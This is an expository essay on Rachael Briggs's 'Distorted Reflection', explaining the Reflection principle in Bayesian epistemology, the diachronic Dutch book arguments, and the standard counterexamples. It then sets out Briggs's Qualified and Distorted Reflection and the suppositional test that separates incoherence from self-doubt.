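# Distorted Reflection: Rachael Briggs on deferring to a future self you may distrust

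## The Reflection principle, the bets that support it and the cases against it

The Reflection principle is a proposed rule that a rational person's beliefs today should agree with the beliefs that person expects to hold later. If you are sure that tomorrow you will think rain 80 percent likely, then by this rule you should think it 80 percent likely now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen named the principle in *Belief and the Will* (1984), a year after the statistician Michael Goldstein had argued for much the same condition. Spohn (2023) calls it the basic principle of Bayesian "auto-epistemology", roughly the theory of opinions about one's own opinions. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, tries to account for both the betting argument that supports the principle and a series of apparent counterexamples to it.

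### Degrees of belief and bets

Reflection is a principle in Bayesian epistemology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as the study of norms on degrees of belief, including how they should change with new evidence. A degree of belief, or *credence*, is a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Below, Cr0 stands for a person's current credences and Cr1 for their credences at some later time.

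Bayesians hold that a person's credences at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, a necessary truth gets credence 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

A *conditional credence*, Cr(A | E), is your credence in A on the supposition that E is true. Bayesians define it as Cr(A & E) divided by Cr(E). Before the roll of a fair die, your credence in a three is 1/6; on the supposition that the die lands odd, it is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. *Conditionalization* is the rule that after you learn E, and nothing stronger, your credence in A should equal your earlier credence in A given E. So if a friend looks at the die and tells you only that it landed odd, your credence in a three should rise from 1/6 to 1/3. Your *evidence partition* is the list of things you might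 learn, exactly one of which is true. If your friend will report either "odd" or "even", the partition has those two members.

One traditional argument that credences should follow these rules appeals to betting. If your credence in rain is 0.6, then 60 cents is, given that credence, a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and you should be as willing to buy at that price as to sell. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable given your credences, that together guarantee you a loss. Suppose you have credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. You will pay $1.20 for a ticket on each, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so you lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. The loss is only a sign of the underlying problem, which is that your two credences add up to more than 1, violating the axioms.

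In a *diachronic* Dutch book, the bets are made at different times, and the agent buys back at a high price what he sold at a low one. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives the example of a small boy who values one block as much as three marbles today, but knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. The boy sells three marbles for one block now and buys three marbles back for nine blocks a year later. He ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks, though each trade seemed fair to him when he made it.

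### What Reflection requires

In symbols, the principle is

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r.

According to the Reflection principle, your current credence in A, conditional on your later credence in A being r, should be r. Briggs describes this as treating your future self as an "expert", a term from Haim Gaifman.

You usually do not know what you will think later, and Reflection then requires your present credence to equal your expected future credence. Suppose you think it equally likely that your credence in A tomorrow will be 0.6 or 0.2. By Reflection, your credence in A today is 0.6 conditional on the first possibility and 0.2 conditional on the second. The probability axioms then fix your credence today as the average of the two, weighted by how likely you think each possibility is: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A credence of 0.7 today would be strange, since it is higher than any credence you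 think you might have tomorrow.

Van Fraassen does not believe that rationality requires people to change their minds only by conditionalizing on evidence. He therefore needs another account of what separates a sensible change of mind from an arbitrary one, and he offers Reflection as part of that account.

In 1984 van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book and by arguing that a judgment of probability is a kind of commitment, which a person of integrity stands behind. By 1995 he no longer wanted to rely on the bets, because they bring in a model of decision-making that may be too simple. He argued instead from the case of a weather forecaster who announces on the evening news that the chance of rain is 50 percent, then updates the forecast overnight. Suppose someone studies the forecaster's procedures and finds that every possible run of overnight data will bring the figure below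 20 percent by morning. Then the evening forecast is a bad estimate of the morning one, and the forecaster could have known this. Van Fraassen draws from this case the more general principle that your current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions you think you may later come to have. He derives the 1984 formula from this principle for someone who has precise credences and always knows what they are.

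He adds that anyone who conditionalizes satisfies the general principle automatically, since a credence is always an average of the credences conditional on each member of an evidence partition. But as Briggs reports, Jonathan Weisberg pointed out in 2007 that this step depends on treating the opinions a person might in fact reach as the same as the opinions they *think* they might reach, and these can differ because even a perfect conditionalizer can doubt that they are one.

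### The Dutch book for Reflection

Van Fraassen's original argument starts with someone who breaks Reflection about some proposition A. Their present credence in A is only 0.6 on the supposition that their later credence in A will be 0.8. They also have a credence of 0.5 that their later credence will be 0.8. In Briggs's notation, r = 0.8, n = Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = 0.6 and d = Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) = 0.5. A bookmaker who knows no more than the agent arranges three bets and takes the buyer's side of each.

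Bets 1 and 2 happen now. Bet 1 pays the buyer +0.4 if A is true and −0.6 if A is false, but is called off unless the agent's later credence in A is 0.8. Bet 2 is on that later credence, and pays the buyer −0.1 if it is 0.8 and +0.1 otherwise. Bet 3 happens later, and only if the agent's credence in A has become 0.8. It pays the buyer −0.2 if A is true and +0.8 if A is false.

By the agent's lights each of these is fair, which means that its expected value is zero for both sides:

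- Bet 1, given that it is on: 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.
- Bet 2: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.
- Bet 3, by the credence of 0.8 that the agent has when it comes: 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

The agent therefore has no objection to taking the other side of all three. The results for the agent are these:

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later credence is 0.8, A is true | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
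| Later credence is 0.8, A is false | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Later credence is not 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The bets work like the boy's trick with the marbles. In bet 1 the agent sells, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A. In bet 3 the agent buys the same ticket back for 80 cents. Together these bets lose 20 cents, but only if the agent's later credence in A is 0.8. Bet 2 spreads the loss, so the agent loses 10 cents whether or not the later credence is 0.8.

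In general, the sure loss is d(r − n). If r is smaller than n, the bookmaker swaps sides and the agent still loses. The loss vanishes only when r equals n, as Reflection requires. The construction works only if the conditional credence is well defined, the agent still has a definite credence in A later on, and the agent gives some chance to that later credence being r.

### Six cases against the principle

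Briggs sorts the counterexamples in the literature into six types, roughly following an earlier classification by the philosopher Luc Bovens.

In David Christensen's (1991) example of future irrationality, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, then by Reflection you should already be 99 percent confident that you can fly, even though taking LSQ is no evidence that you can.

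In William Talbott's (1991) example of memory loss, you are eating spaghetti and meatballs. You know that you will later forget what you ate tonight and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection then requires your credence to be 0.1 now, even though you are eating it.

In Frank Arntzenius's (2003) case of apparent memory loss, monks escort you to Shangri-la by a route decided by a fair coin. If it lands heads, you go through the mountains. If tails, you go by sea, and on arrival the monks replace your memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. You are now on the mountain path. When you arrive, you will remember the mountains, but you would remember them whichever route you had taken, so your credence that you came through the mountains will be 1/2. By Reflection, your credence should already be 1/2,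 even though you can see that you are in the mountains.

The case of future misleading evidence comes from Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992). Your friend Persi, a magician, is about to toss a coin. You are 90 percent sure that he knows how it will land, but he is so persuasive that once he has spoken to you, you will be certain he is right. Reflection requires you to be certain now that the coin will land heads, on the supposition that he will convince you it will. But you should have some doubt, because there is a one-in-ten chance that he is only guessing.

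In the case of *current misleading evidence*, you are a scientist at a small-town university with what seems to be strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. You know that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reason. The more confident you are that your credence in the hypothesis will fall to 0.01, the lower Reflection requires that credence to be today. The objection is that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it, and that you should keep your view until the evidence arrives. Briggs adapts the case from Bovens's *P and I will believe that not-P* (1995).

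The last case, which is Briggs's own, involves a change in epistemic standards. You are an agnostic considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, who think that belief is partly up to the will. You expect that studying there would make you a theist. On the supposition that you will come to believe in God to degree 0.9, Reflection requires your credence now to be 0.9, which makes your enrolment look like evidence that God exists.

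Of the six cases, LSQ and the spaghetti seem close to decisive. The scientist's case is much less clear, and Briggs sides with Reflection on one reading of it. None of the six depends on the mishap actually happening. As Briggs observes, it is enough that you give some credence to the possibility, and it is hard to see how admitting that you are fallible could be irrational.

Maher also shows that someone who accepts Reflection even for drugs like LSQ must accept odd advice about how to act. A bookmaker offers you a bet on a coin toss in which you name a side, win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong. With a credence of 1/2 in each side, you expect to lose 50 cents, so you decline. Someone then offers you a free, harmless pill that will make you certain how the coin will land, though you cannot tell beforehand which side you will be certain of. If you satisfy Reflection, you are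 already sure that whatever the pill leads you to believe will be true. You should therefore take the pill, place the bet and expect to win $1. But the pill has no connection with the coin, so betting after you take it is no better than picking a side at random.

### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen knew of the drug and memory cases by 1995 but did not weaken the principle. He answers the memory case by saying that if you are asked a year from now whether you ate a croissant this morning, you should say how often you used to eat them and have no opinion about that particular day. You would then have no later credence of 0.1 for your present credence to conflict with.

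He offers a dilemma for cases involving drugs, drink and sirens. If you still control how you change your mind, the right response to a warning is to resolve to change it only for good reasons. His example is a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have that deficiency for five years. The scientist should say that, having been warned, he will take care not to mistake an inclination towards materialism for a considered view, rather than predict his conversion as he might predict grey hair. If the influence is too strong for you to control, what you later say is no more your opinion than words spoken under hypnosis, and Reflection does not apply because it concerns only your genuine future opinions.

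This works well enough at the extremes, but van Fraassen admits that there is a continuum between them. He mentions a diner who, after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy, speaks confidently of driving home. The diner seems to have an opinion, though a bad one. Arntzenius's Shangri-la case, published eight years later, is even harder to fit in. The traveller in Shangri-la is lucid, in control and responding sensibly to what they know. They also have a definite credence of 1/2 because the coin is fair, so the answer about the croissant does not apply either.

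The appeal to integrity also faces an objection. In 1984 van Fraassen compared breaking Reflection to saying that you might not marry someone even if you promised to. Maher replies that the comparison is wrong, because a person who breaks Reflection is declining now to endorse the commitments they will have later, not expecting to act against them when the time comes. They are more like someone who says today that it would be foolish ever to decide on that marriage, and saying so shows no lack of integrity.

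### The same bets for conditionalization

If the counterexamples are good, something must be wrong with the Dutch book for Reflection. But nearly the same Dutch book supports conditionalization, the rule Bayesians use to explain learning from evidence. Maher calls the two arguments essentially the same. David Lewis devised the version for conditionalization first, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

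Suppose your credence in A given E is 0.6, your credence in E is 0.5, and when you learn E you move to a credence of 0.8 in A, where conditionalization requires 0.6. The three bets are the same as before, with "E is true" in place of "the later credence is 0.8". You sell a ticket on A for 60 cents, on condition that E is true, and on learning E you buy it back for 80. A side bet on E spreads the loss, so you lose 10 cents whether or not E is true. The argument assumes that the things you might learn form a partition and that you never mistake your evidence, meaning that you become certain of E only if E is true, and certain that it is false only if it is false.

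*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* describes Dutch books as delivering "some results that we want, and some results that we don't". If we accept the Dutch book reasoning for both Reflection and conditionalization, we must agree that a person about to take LSQ should expect to fly, but if we reject it for both, we lose a main argument for conditionalization. Some philosophers accept that loss. Christensen gives up diachronic Dutch books altogether, because he thinks a clash between your present and later beliefs is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Maher concludes that neither rule binds a rational person in all circumstances, though other things being equal, a person never gains anything by violating conditionalization.

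Briggs wants to keep conditionalization as a requirement of coherence, along with the Dutch book argument for it, but give up unrestricted Reflection. Briggs must therefore say when a future opinion deserves full trust, and explain why a sure loss should count against someone who fails to conditionalize but not in the same way against someone who distrusts their future self.

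## How far to trust a future opinion: Qualified and Distorted Reflection

The paper is also a chapter of Briggs's doctoral dissertation, *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), which is about when and how people should qualify their deference to experts. Briggs gives two rules for when the expert is your future self. Qualified Reflection sets out conditions under which you should defer completely. Distorted Reflection corrects the future opinion when you doubt that those conditions hold.

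### Qualified Reflection

Let B stand for any member of your evidence partition, so that each B is a full account of something you might learn between now and later. According to Qualified Reflection, Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r, provided that for every B:

- (i) Cr0(Cr0(A | B) = Cr1(A | B)) = 1. You are certain that your later credence in A given B will be the same as your present one.
- (ii) Cr0(B | Cr1(B) = 1) = 1. On the supposition that you will become certain of B, you are certain that B is true.

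Clause (i) is about how you will respond to evidence, and clause (ii) is about whether the evidence will be true. If a friend is going to tell you whether a die landed odd or even, clause (i) requires you to be sure that you will still take "odd" to give a three a probability of 1/3. Clause (ii) requires you to be sure that you won't mishear "even" as "odd".

Briggs derives the principle from the probability axioms and three idealizing assumptions: you are a perfect introspecter (you are certain what your own credences are), the things you might learn form a partition, and you can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

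A small example shows how the proof works. Your friend will tell you whether a die landed in the lowest pair (one or two), the middle pair (three or four) or the top pair (five or six). Let A be the proposition that it landed two or three. Your credence in A will be 1/2 if you hear "lowest" or "middle", and 0 if you hear "top". Suppose that your later credence will be 1/2. Then you will have heard "lowest" or "middle", and by clause (ii) what you heard will be true. By clause (i), your current credence in A given either report is also 1/2. Your current credence in A, on the supposition that one or the other is true, is an average of these two values, so it is 1/2 as well.

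The general proof takes the same steps, starting with every B that would lead you to a credence of r in A. Clause (ii) lets you replace "I will become certain of B" with "B is true", and by clause (i), your present credence in A given each of these Bs is r. Any average of these credences is therefore r, however likely you think each B is.

### The earlier proposals

Other philosophers had already suggested restricting Reflection to futures you trust. In 1999, Ned Hall required that you expect to receive veridical evidence and to respond to it rationally. Simon Evnine required that you know your beliefs will improve over time. In his book *Epistemic Dimensions of Personhood*, Evnine also argues that the nature of persons requires them to treat their future selves as experts. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga ties complete deference to trust in both your future information and your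 future judgment.

Briggs argues that the two clauses make Hall's, Elga's and Evnine's ideas exact. Together, the clauses are Hall's condition. Someone who expects to conditionalize trusts both their memory and their judgment, as Elga requires, and conditionalizing on true evidence is an improvement in Evnine's sense.

The fit with Elga is looser than this suggests, because he doesn't want Reflection to fall silent when you expect to forget something. He distinguishes an *expert*, whose opinion you simply adopt, from a *guru*, whose judgment you trust but who lacks some of your information. You should believe what the guru would believe if given that information. Applied to your future self, the rule is

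Cr0(A | my later credences are c) = c(A | X),

where X is whatever you know now and will have lost by then. Someone who expects to forget this morning's sushi should therefore ask how likely their later self would think it, given today's vivid memories of eating it. Qualified Reflection gives this person no advice, and Briggs has to leave the case to Distorted Reflection.

In the closest earlier result, from 2007, Jonathan Weisberg derived Reflection from clause (i), the first two of Briggs's idealizing assumptions, and certainty that you will *remain* a perfect introspecter. (Briggs's footnote gives the conclusion as conditionalization, evidently a slip for Reflection.) Briggs replaces the last assumption with clause (ii) and certainty that conditionalization is the right rule. Briggs notes that Weisberg's assumption implies both of these but not vice versa, so the new result is slightly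 stronger.

### How much the assumptions matter

Briggs points out that perfect introspection implies a version of Reflection for your present credences. If you suppose that your present credence in A is r, your credence in A on that supposition must be r. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, rejects even this. He borrows an example from Sherrilyn Roush in which you witness a crime and think that John did it, but have strong evidence that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If you suppose that your credence in John's guilt is 0.95, you might reasonably think, on that supposition, that his guilt is less likely than that. Rescorla doubts that any weakened form of Reflection will yield a substantial, well-motivated rule for creatures who can be wrong about their own minds.

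Aaron Bronfman is more hopeful. He observes that the intuitive case for Reflection is that you will reason well and gain information, which seems unrelated to having perfect access to your own beliefs. He proposes that the formal arguments assume self-trust instead of perfect introspection. If this works, assuming perfect introspection only simplifies the proof and is not part of the reason to defer.

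Without the partition assumption, Reflection can fail even if you conditionalize perfectly and never believe anything false. Suppose you have a credence of 0.1 that there will be a fire drill this afternoon, and that a bell will ring if and only if there is one. You would notice the bell, but you wouldn't notice its absence. You will therefore either learn that the bell rang or learn nothing, and learning nothing doesn't rule out the bell, so the propositions you might learn don't form a partition. If you learn nothing, your credence in a drill will stay at 0.1. But that will happen only if the bell doesn't ring, so your current credence in a drill, conditional on your credence staying at 0.1, should be 0 rather than the 0.1 Reflection requires.

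MIT OpenCourseWare's *Briggs ‘Distorted Reflection’* (2020), a set of seminar questions, includes a case that seems harder. A gun owner wants to believe that gun control laws do little to reduce violent crime, and plans to read all and only the studies that support this view. Because the studies do support it, the gun owner predicts becoming rationally more confident after reading them. Reflection implies that the gun owner should become more confident now, before reading any of them.

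But each B has to include *everything* the gun owner learns, and the gun owner also knows how the studies were chosen. Since the gun owner was already certain that the studies would all point one way, learning that they do provides no new evidence. Individual studies may be stronger or weaker than expected, but the expected change in credence is zero for someone who conditionalizes. A gun owner who still expects to become more confident must expect to ignore how the studies were selected, and so violates clause (i).

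### Measuring the distrust

Qualified Reflection does not apply to anyone who has even a small doubt that they will conditionalize, so Briggs looks for a rule that covers people who are only fairly confident in their future selves.

How much you trust a future opinion may depend on what the opinion is. In Briggs's example, a credence of 0.45 in some hard-to-verify scientific hypothesis might well come from good evidence and sensible reasoning, while a credence of 1 is more likely to come from some error. Elga makes a similar point about a weather forecaster: if she is confident of snow, you will believe her, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, you will conclude that she is crazy. So Briggs defines a separate correction for each value of r. This is the *expected departure* from conditionalization on veridical evidence:

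D_r = Σ [r − Cr0(A | W)] × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

Each W is a way of arriving at the credence r. It combines one member B of the evidence partition with the proposition that your later credence in A is r. B is the member that is *true*, which may not be the one you become certain of.

The part in square brackets is the gap between the credence you will have and the credence you now think W supports. If the gap is positive, you will be too confident of A, and if it is negative, you won't be confident enough. The rest of the term weights the gap by how likely W is, given that you end up at r. D_r is therefore the average gap over all the ways of ending up at r.

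Distorted Reflection subtracts this average from the future credence:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D_r

We can derive the rule by splitting the sum for D_r in two. The weights add up to 1, so the average of r is r. The average of Cr0(A | W), over all the ways of ending up at r, is Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r). So D_r equals r − Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r), and rearranging gives the rule. If D_r is zero, the rule is ordinary Reflection.

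### Persi and LSQ

For example, Persi the magician has a 10 percent chance of only guessing how the coin landed, and a guess is right half the time. If he reports heads, the evidence supports heads to degree 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, but your credence will be 1. You will become certain of heads only if he reports heads, so D = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Distorted Reflection therefore sets your present credence in heads at 0.95, on the supposition that he will convince you of heads.

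Briggs then supposes that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, though you will believe him either way. There are now two ways to become certain of heads:

| Persi's report | Chance | Credence it supports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, slowly | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, quickly | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average gap is (0 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.05, as before. In the first version you are sure to be slightly too confident, and in the second you will probably be exactly right but might be badly wrong. Both versions require the same correction, so it makes no difference how finely you divide the evidence.

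The drug LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly. Briggs begins with a version of the case in which no evidence could justify such confidence and having it tells you nothing about whether you can fly. Every gap is then 0.99 minus your present credence, and so is D. The formula therefore gives your present credence, which means you should ignore the future opinion.

In a more interesting version, there is a 0.001 chance, whether or not you take the drug, that God will descend from the clouds and announce that you can fly. The announcement would justify a credence of 0.99 that you can fly. Without it, the right credence is 0.001. LSQ works by making you certain that you have heard the announcement, even if you haven't, so clause (ii) fails.

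Briggs leaves the chance of taking the drug open, so suppose that it is 0.1. The chance that you take it and there is no announcement is 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999. Adding the 0.001 chance of a real announcement gives a total chance of 0.1009 that you will end up at 0.99. So

D = (0.99 − 0.001) × 0.0999 / 0.1009 ≈ 0.979,

and on the supposition that you will be 99 percent confident that you can fly, your credence now should be about 0.011. If the chance of taking the drug is only 0.001, D falls to about 0.494 and your credence should be about 0.50. The arithmetic is like that of a medical test for a rare disease, where what a positive result means depends on how common false positives are compared with the disease.

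The second figure also shows that one of Briggs's summaries is too simple. Briggs introduces Distorted Reflection by saying that an agent who is nearly certain that they will conditionalize should come close to obeying Reflection. In this case you are 99.9 percent certain of conditionalizing on true evidence, yet Reflection is off by almost half, because a credence of 0.99 is so unlikely that even a rare mishap accounts for half the chance of reaching it. The size of the error depends on how much you trust yourself *on the supposition that* you end up at r, which D_r measures.

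### The other four cases

The spaghetti dinner violates clause (i), since nothing you learn later should make you doubt the spaghetti you can see on your plate. If your credence in spaghetti is 0.99 now and you expect it to be 0.1 later, D is 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89. Subtracting D from 0.1 gives 0.99, so the memory lapse you expect should not change your credence tonight. Elga's guru rule gives the same result.

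Briggs treats Shangri-la as the same kind of case. You will remember the mountains but doubt the memory, so your credence will fall from 1 to 1/2, though conditionalization would have kept it at 1. Violating clause (i) only means expecting your later credences to differ from your present conditional ones. It doesn't require expecting to be foolish, since you have done nothing foolish in this case.

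Briggs accepts that Reflection does bind the small-town scientist, who expects to learn only true things and to respond to them properly. The scientist's current credence in the hypothesis, conditional on that credence later falling to 0.01, should therefore be 0.01. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the scientist already has some relevant evidence in the record of other small-town scientists. Suppose the scientist is 80 percent sure of justifiably ending up at 0.01. Even if they would be completely certain of the hypothesis otherwise, their credence now can be at most 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208. A scientist who wants to remain 90 percent confident has to give up the prediction or suspect that the coming doubts will be unjustified, and the second option makes the example similar to Persi or LSQ. Briggs allows that scientists may have practical reasons to believe in their work more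 strongly than the evidence warrants, but these are not reasons to think the work is right.

Briggs offers three readings of the William James University case, where you expect to become a theist. If the university would ruin your standards, the case is like LSQ, and you needn't defer. If it would teach you to notice a kind of sentimental evidence you have been missing, you are like the scientist and should defer. If it would do some of both, or you don't know which it would do, the case is like Persi's, and you should defer with a correction. Briggs admits that the account doesn't cover one version of the second reading, in which the university gives you good reason to question conditionalization itself. An agnostic who takes that possibility seriously no longer meets the third idealizing assumption.

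### Errors that cancel

Since D_r is an average, it can be zero even if you are sure to make a mistake. Suppose your later credence of 0.7 might come from overrating evidence that supports 0.6 or from underrating evidence that supports 0.8, and you think these are equally likely. The gaps of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel, so you should adopt the 0.7 even though you don't trust the reasoning behind it. Briggs calls this a lucky evidential coincidence, and it depends on your not knowing which way you will err.

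Briggs finds this coincidence in "Rational Joe", a character Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock invented in 1994 to defend Reflection as a description of a mildly idealized thinker. Joe sometimes misjudges his evidence but corrects himself as soon as he notices. Because he expects to overestimate as much as he underestimates, Briggs concludes that he obeys Reflection. Briggs objects that most of us have faults we know about but can't correct, and that copying Joe would be like copying the angels' policy of never apologizing.

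For Joe to obey Reflection, his errors must also cancel within each group of cases that end in the same credence, not only overall. Suppose his evidence will certainly support A to degree 0.5, and he is equally likely to misjudge it as 0.4 or as 0.6. His errors cancel overall, and his expected later credence is 0.5. But if he ends up at 0.6, he must have overestimated, so D is 0.1. His credence now in A, on the supposition that he ends up at 0.6, should therefore be 0.5, whereas Reflection requires 0.6.

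In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves a related result in the other direction. A modeller can represent a shift from present credences to a set of possible later ones as conditioning if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. This result concerns what a model can represent, so it doesn't show that a person who satisfies such a principle is learning by conditionalizing, or expects to.

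### Is the formula trivial?

An obvious objection to Distorted Reflection is that anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms satisfies it, as long as the terms are defined. D_r is just r − Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r), so the rule reduces to the statement that Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) equals itself. A person who believes that LSQ reveals the truth about human flight has a credence of 0.99 that they can fly, given any evidence and the drug-induced opinion. Their D is therefore zero, and they satisfy both Reflection and Distorted Reflection even if their trust in the drug is unreasonable.

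Briggs accepts that Distorted Reflection is only a consequence of the probability calculus, and compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also lets people work out a hard-to-calculate probability from easier ones. This seems a fair defence of its usefulness, because it is hard to say directly how much to trust your future certainty about Persi's coin and much easier to say how often he guesses. But you have to judge your own reliability separately, just as a doctor using Bayes's theorem has to find out separately how reliable a test is. In 2023 Spohn still found no clear ideas in the literature about whether and how to amend Reflection, and Distorted Reflection doesn't settle the question, since every coherent person already satisfies it.

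There is also a question about what D_r measures. Briggs says the rule requires your credence to match the one you would expect to have later if you conditionalized on veridical evidence. But the formula uses your credence given W, which includes your future opinion as well as the evidence. Briggs says that the opinion will typically be irrelevant once the evidence is given, but when it is relevant, the description doesn't match the formula.

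For example, an experienced nurse might expect to end up 80 percent confident that a patient will get worse. The evidence partition consists of the possible states of the patient's chart, and the nurse knows that the chart will support a credence of only 0.5. The nurse also knows that when they have felt this confident about patients with such charts, they have been right 80 percent of the time, presumably because they notice things the chart leaves out. Given both the chart and the hunch, the nurse's present credence is 0.8, so D is zero and, by the formula, the nurse should trust the hunch. That is good advice, but conditionalizing on the chart alone would have given 0.5, so D doesn't measure the nurse's departure from conditionalization, which is 0.3. A nonzero D_r does show that one of Briggs's clauses or idealizing assumptions fails, but D_r can be zero even if the future self doesn't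 conditionalize at all.

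## Does breaking Reflection show inconsistency or only self-doubt?

Christensen rejects both diachronic Dutch books. He accepts that a Dutch book made of simultaneous bets shows a real conflict among your beliefs, as if you believed A and not-A at once. But in his view, a diachronic book shows only that your beliefs today conflict with later ones, which is true of anyone who believes A and then changes their mind.

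Briggs replies that people need credences to draw inferences and make plans, and that they could do neither if their earlier and later selves agreed no more than two strangers do. A requirement of coherence over time must leave people free to change their minds, but it should rule out policies for changing them that make no sense from their current point of view. Briggs thinks conditionalization does both.

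The reply works best for policies a person already has. If your credence in A given E is 0.6 but you plan to move to 0.8 on learning E, your plan conflicts with your current credences, and even Christensen could object to that. It is less clear what is incoherent about someone who plans to conditionalize and then doesn't.

### Believing that you contradict yourself

If coherence over time is a real requirement, Briggs can't dismiss the Dutch book for Reflection just because its bets come at different times. Briggs argues instead that some Dutch books, diachronic or not, expose a milder problem than incoherence.

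Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because there is no possible world where both beliefs are true. But someone who believes *that they believe* both A and not-A could well be right, since people do contradict themselves, and they may have good evidence for it. Briggs calls this *self-doubt*, which means suspecting that your beliefs are or will be incoherent, whether or not they are. A self-doubter must still be wrong about something, because either they are mistaken about what they believe, or they do believe both A and not-A, and one of those beliefs is false.

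Briggs compares self-doubt with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it". If you believe it is raining and believe that you don't believe it, your second belief must be false. But it could easily be raining without your believing it, and Moore pointed out that we can easily understand the supposition that one of our beliefs is false. Briggs turns this into a test. If two things are incoherent to believe together, they are just as incoherent to suppose together. You can coherently suppose that you have contradictory beliefs, but not that a claim is both true and false.

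### The suppositional test

In the *suppositional test* for bets, we take the bets that your actual credences lead you to accept and work out what they would pay at every possible world, including worlds where your credences are different and you wouldn't have accepted them. The bets show that you are incoherent only if they lose at all of these worlds. An ordinary Dutch book need only lose at the worlds where you would accept it.

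Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that your credences are 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.7 in "A or B". You will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A or B is true, and you will sell similar tickets on A and on B for 30 cents each. These trades leave you 10 cents down. If A or B is true, you then collect $1 and pay out $1, and if neither is true, you collect and pay nothing. You therefore lose 10 cents in every possible world, so you are incoherent.

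Now suppose that your credences in A, B and "A or B" are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. These are coherent, but you are only half sure that the third is 0.6 and suspect that it is 0.7. A bookie can still make you lose. You accept an even bet that pays you 5 cents if your credence in "A or B" is 0.7 and costs you 5 cents if it isn't. You also agree to trade the same three tickets at your own prices, but only if that credence is 0.7. (This assumes that supposing your suspicion is right doesn't change your credences in A, B and "A or B".) Since your credence is really 0.6, the ticket trades are called off and you lose 5 cents on the even bet. If it had been 0.7, you would have won 5 cents on the even bet and lost 10 on the tickets, which is also a net loss of 5 cents.

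But the bets you actually accepted priced the tickets at 30, 30 and 60 cents. In a world where your credence is 0.7, those trades break even and you win 5 cents on the side bet. You don't lose money in every world, so by Briggs's test the bets show self-doubt, not incoherence.

This example works only if the person doesn't know their own present credences, whereas Briggs's proof of Qualified Reflection assumes that people know theirs. Self-doubt about the future doesn't require such ignorance, since you can know exactly what you think now and still suspect that you will reason badly tomorrow.

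### Two verdicts on the same bets

In the Dutch book for Reflection, your credence in A is 0.6 on the supposition that it will later be 0.8, and you think there is an even chance that it will be. Suppose it doesn't become 0.8. Then you have made only the first two bets, and you have lost 10 cents. At a world where your later credence is 0.8 and A is false, those two bets would gain you 60 cents and 10 cents, 70 in all. You would also have made the third bet at that world, and it would have wiped out the gain, but the test counts only the bets you actually made. Briggs concludes that breaking Reflection is a form of self-doubt.

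The same reasoning seems to work for conditionalization. If you learn that E is false, you make only the first two bets, which would gain you 70 cents at a world where E is true and A is false. Briggs excludes this world by adopting Lewis's assumption that you have no chance of mistaking your evidence. The test then includes only worlds where E is false, and your two bets lose 10 cents at all of them. If you learn that E is true, you make all three bets, and they lose 10 cents at every world where E is true. Breaking conditionalization therefore counts as incoherence. The bets are the same in both arguments, so the verdicts differ only because the test includes different worlds.

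Briggs takes from Maher another reason to find the verdicts sensible. If you take the drug LSQ, you violate conditionalization, but if you only think you might take it, you suspect that you will, and this suspicion may be entirely reasonable. Someone who might be force-fed LSQ ought to doubt their future self, as should someone who decides that the drug's mind-expanding effects are worth the damage to their beliefs. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, raises a similar problem for theories of ideal rationality, because even a cognitively perfect thinker might be uncertain of their own perfection.

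### Mahtani's objection

Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that the test classifies some people as incoherent when they are only self-doubting. Suppose you violate Reflection as before, but you will also know tomorrow whether your credence in A is 0.8. That knowledge will be part of your evidence, and the test includes only worlds where your evidence is true. So if your credence tomorrow isn't 0.8, the test excludes the world where you would have gained 70 cents. The bets then lose 10 cents in every remaining world, so the test classifies you as incoherent.

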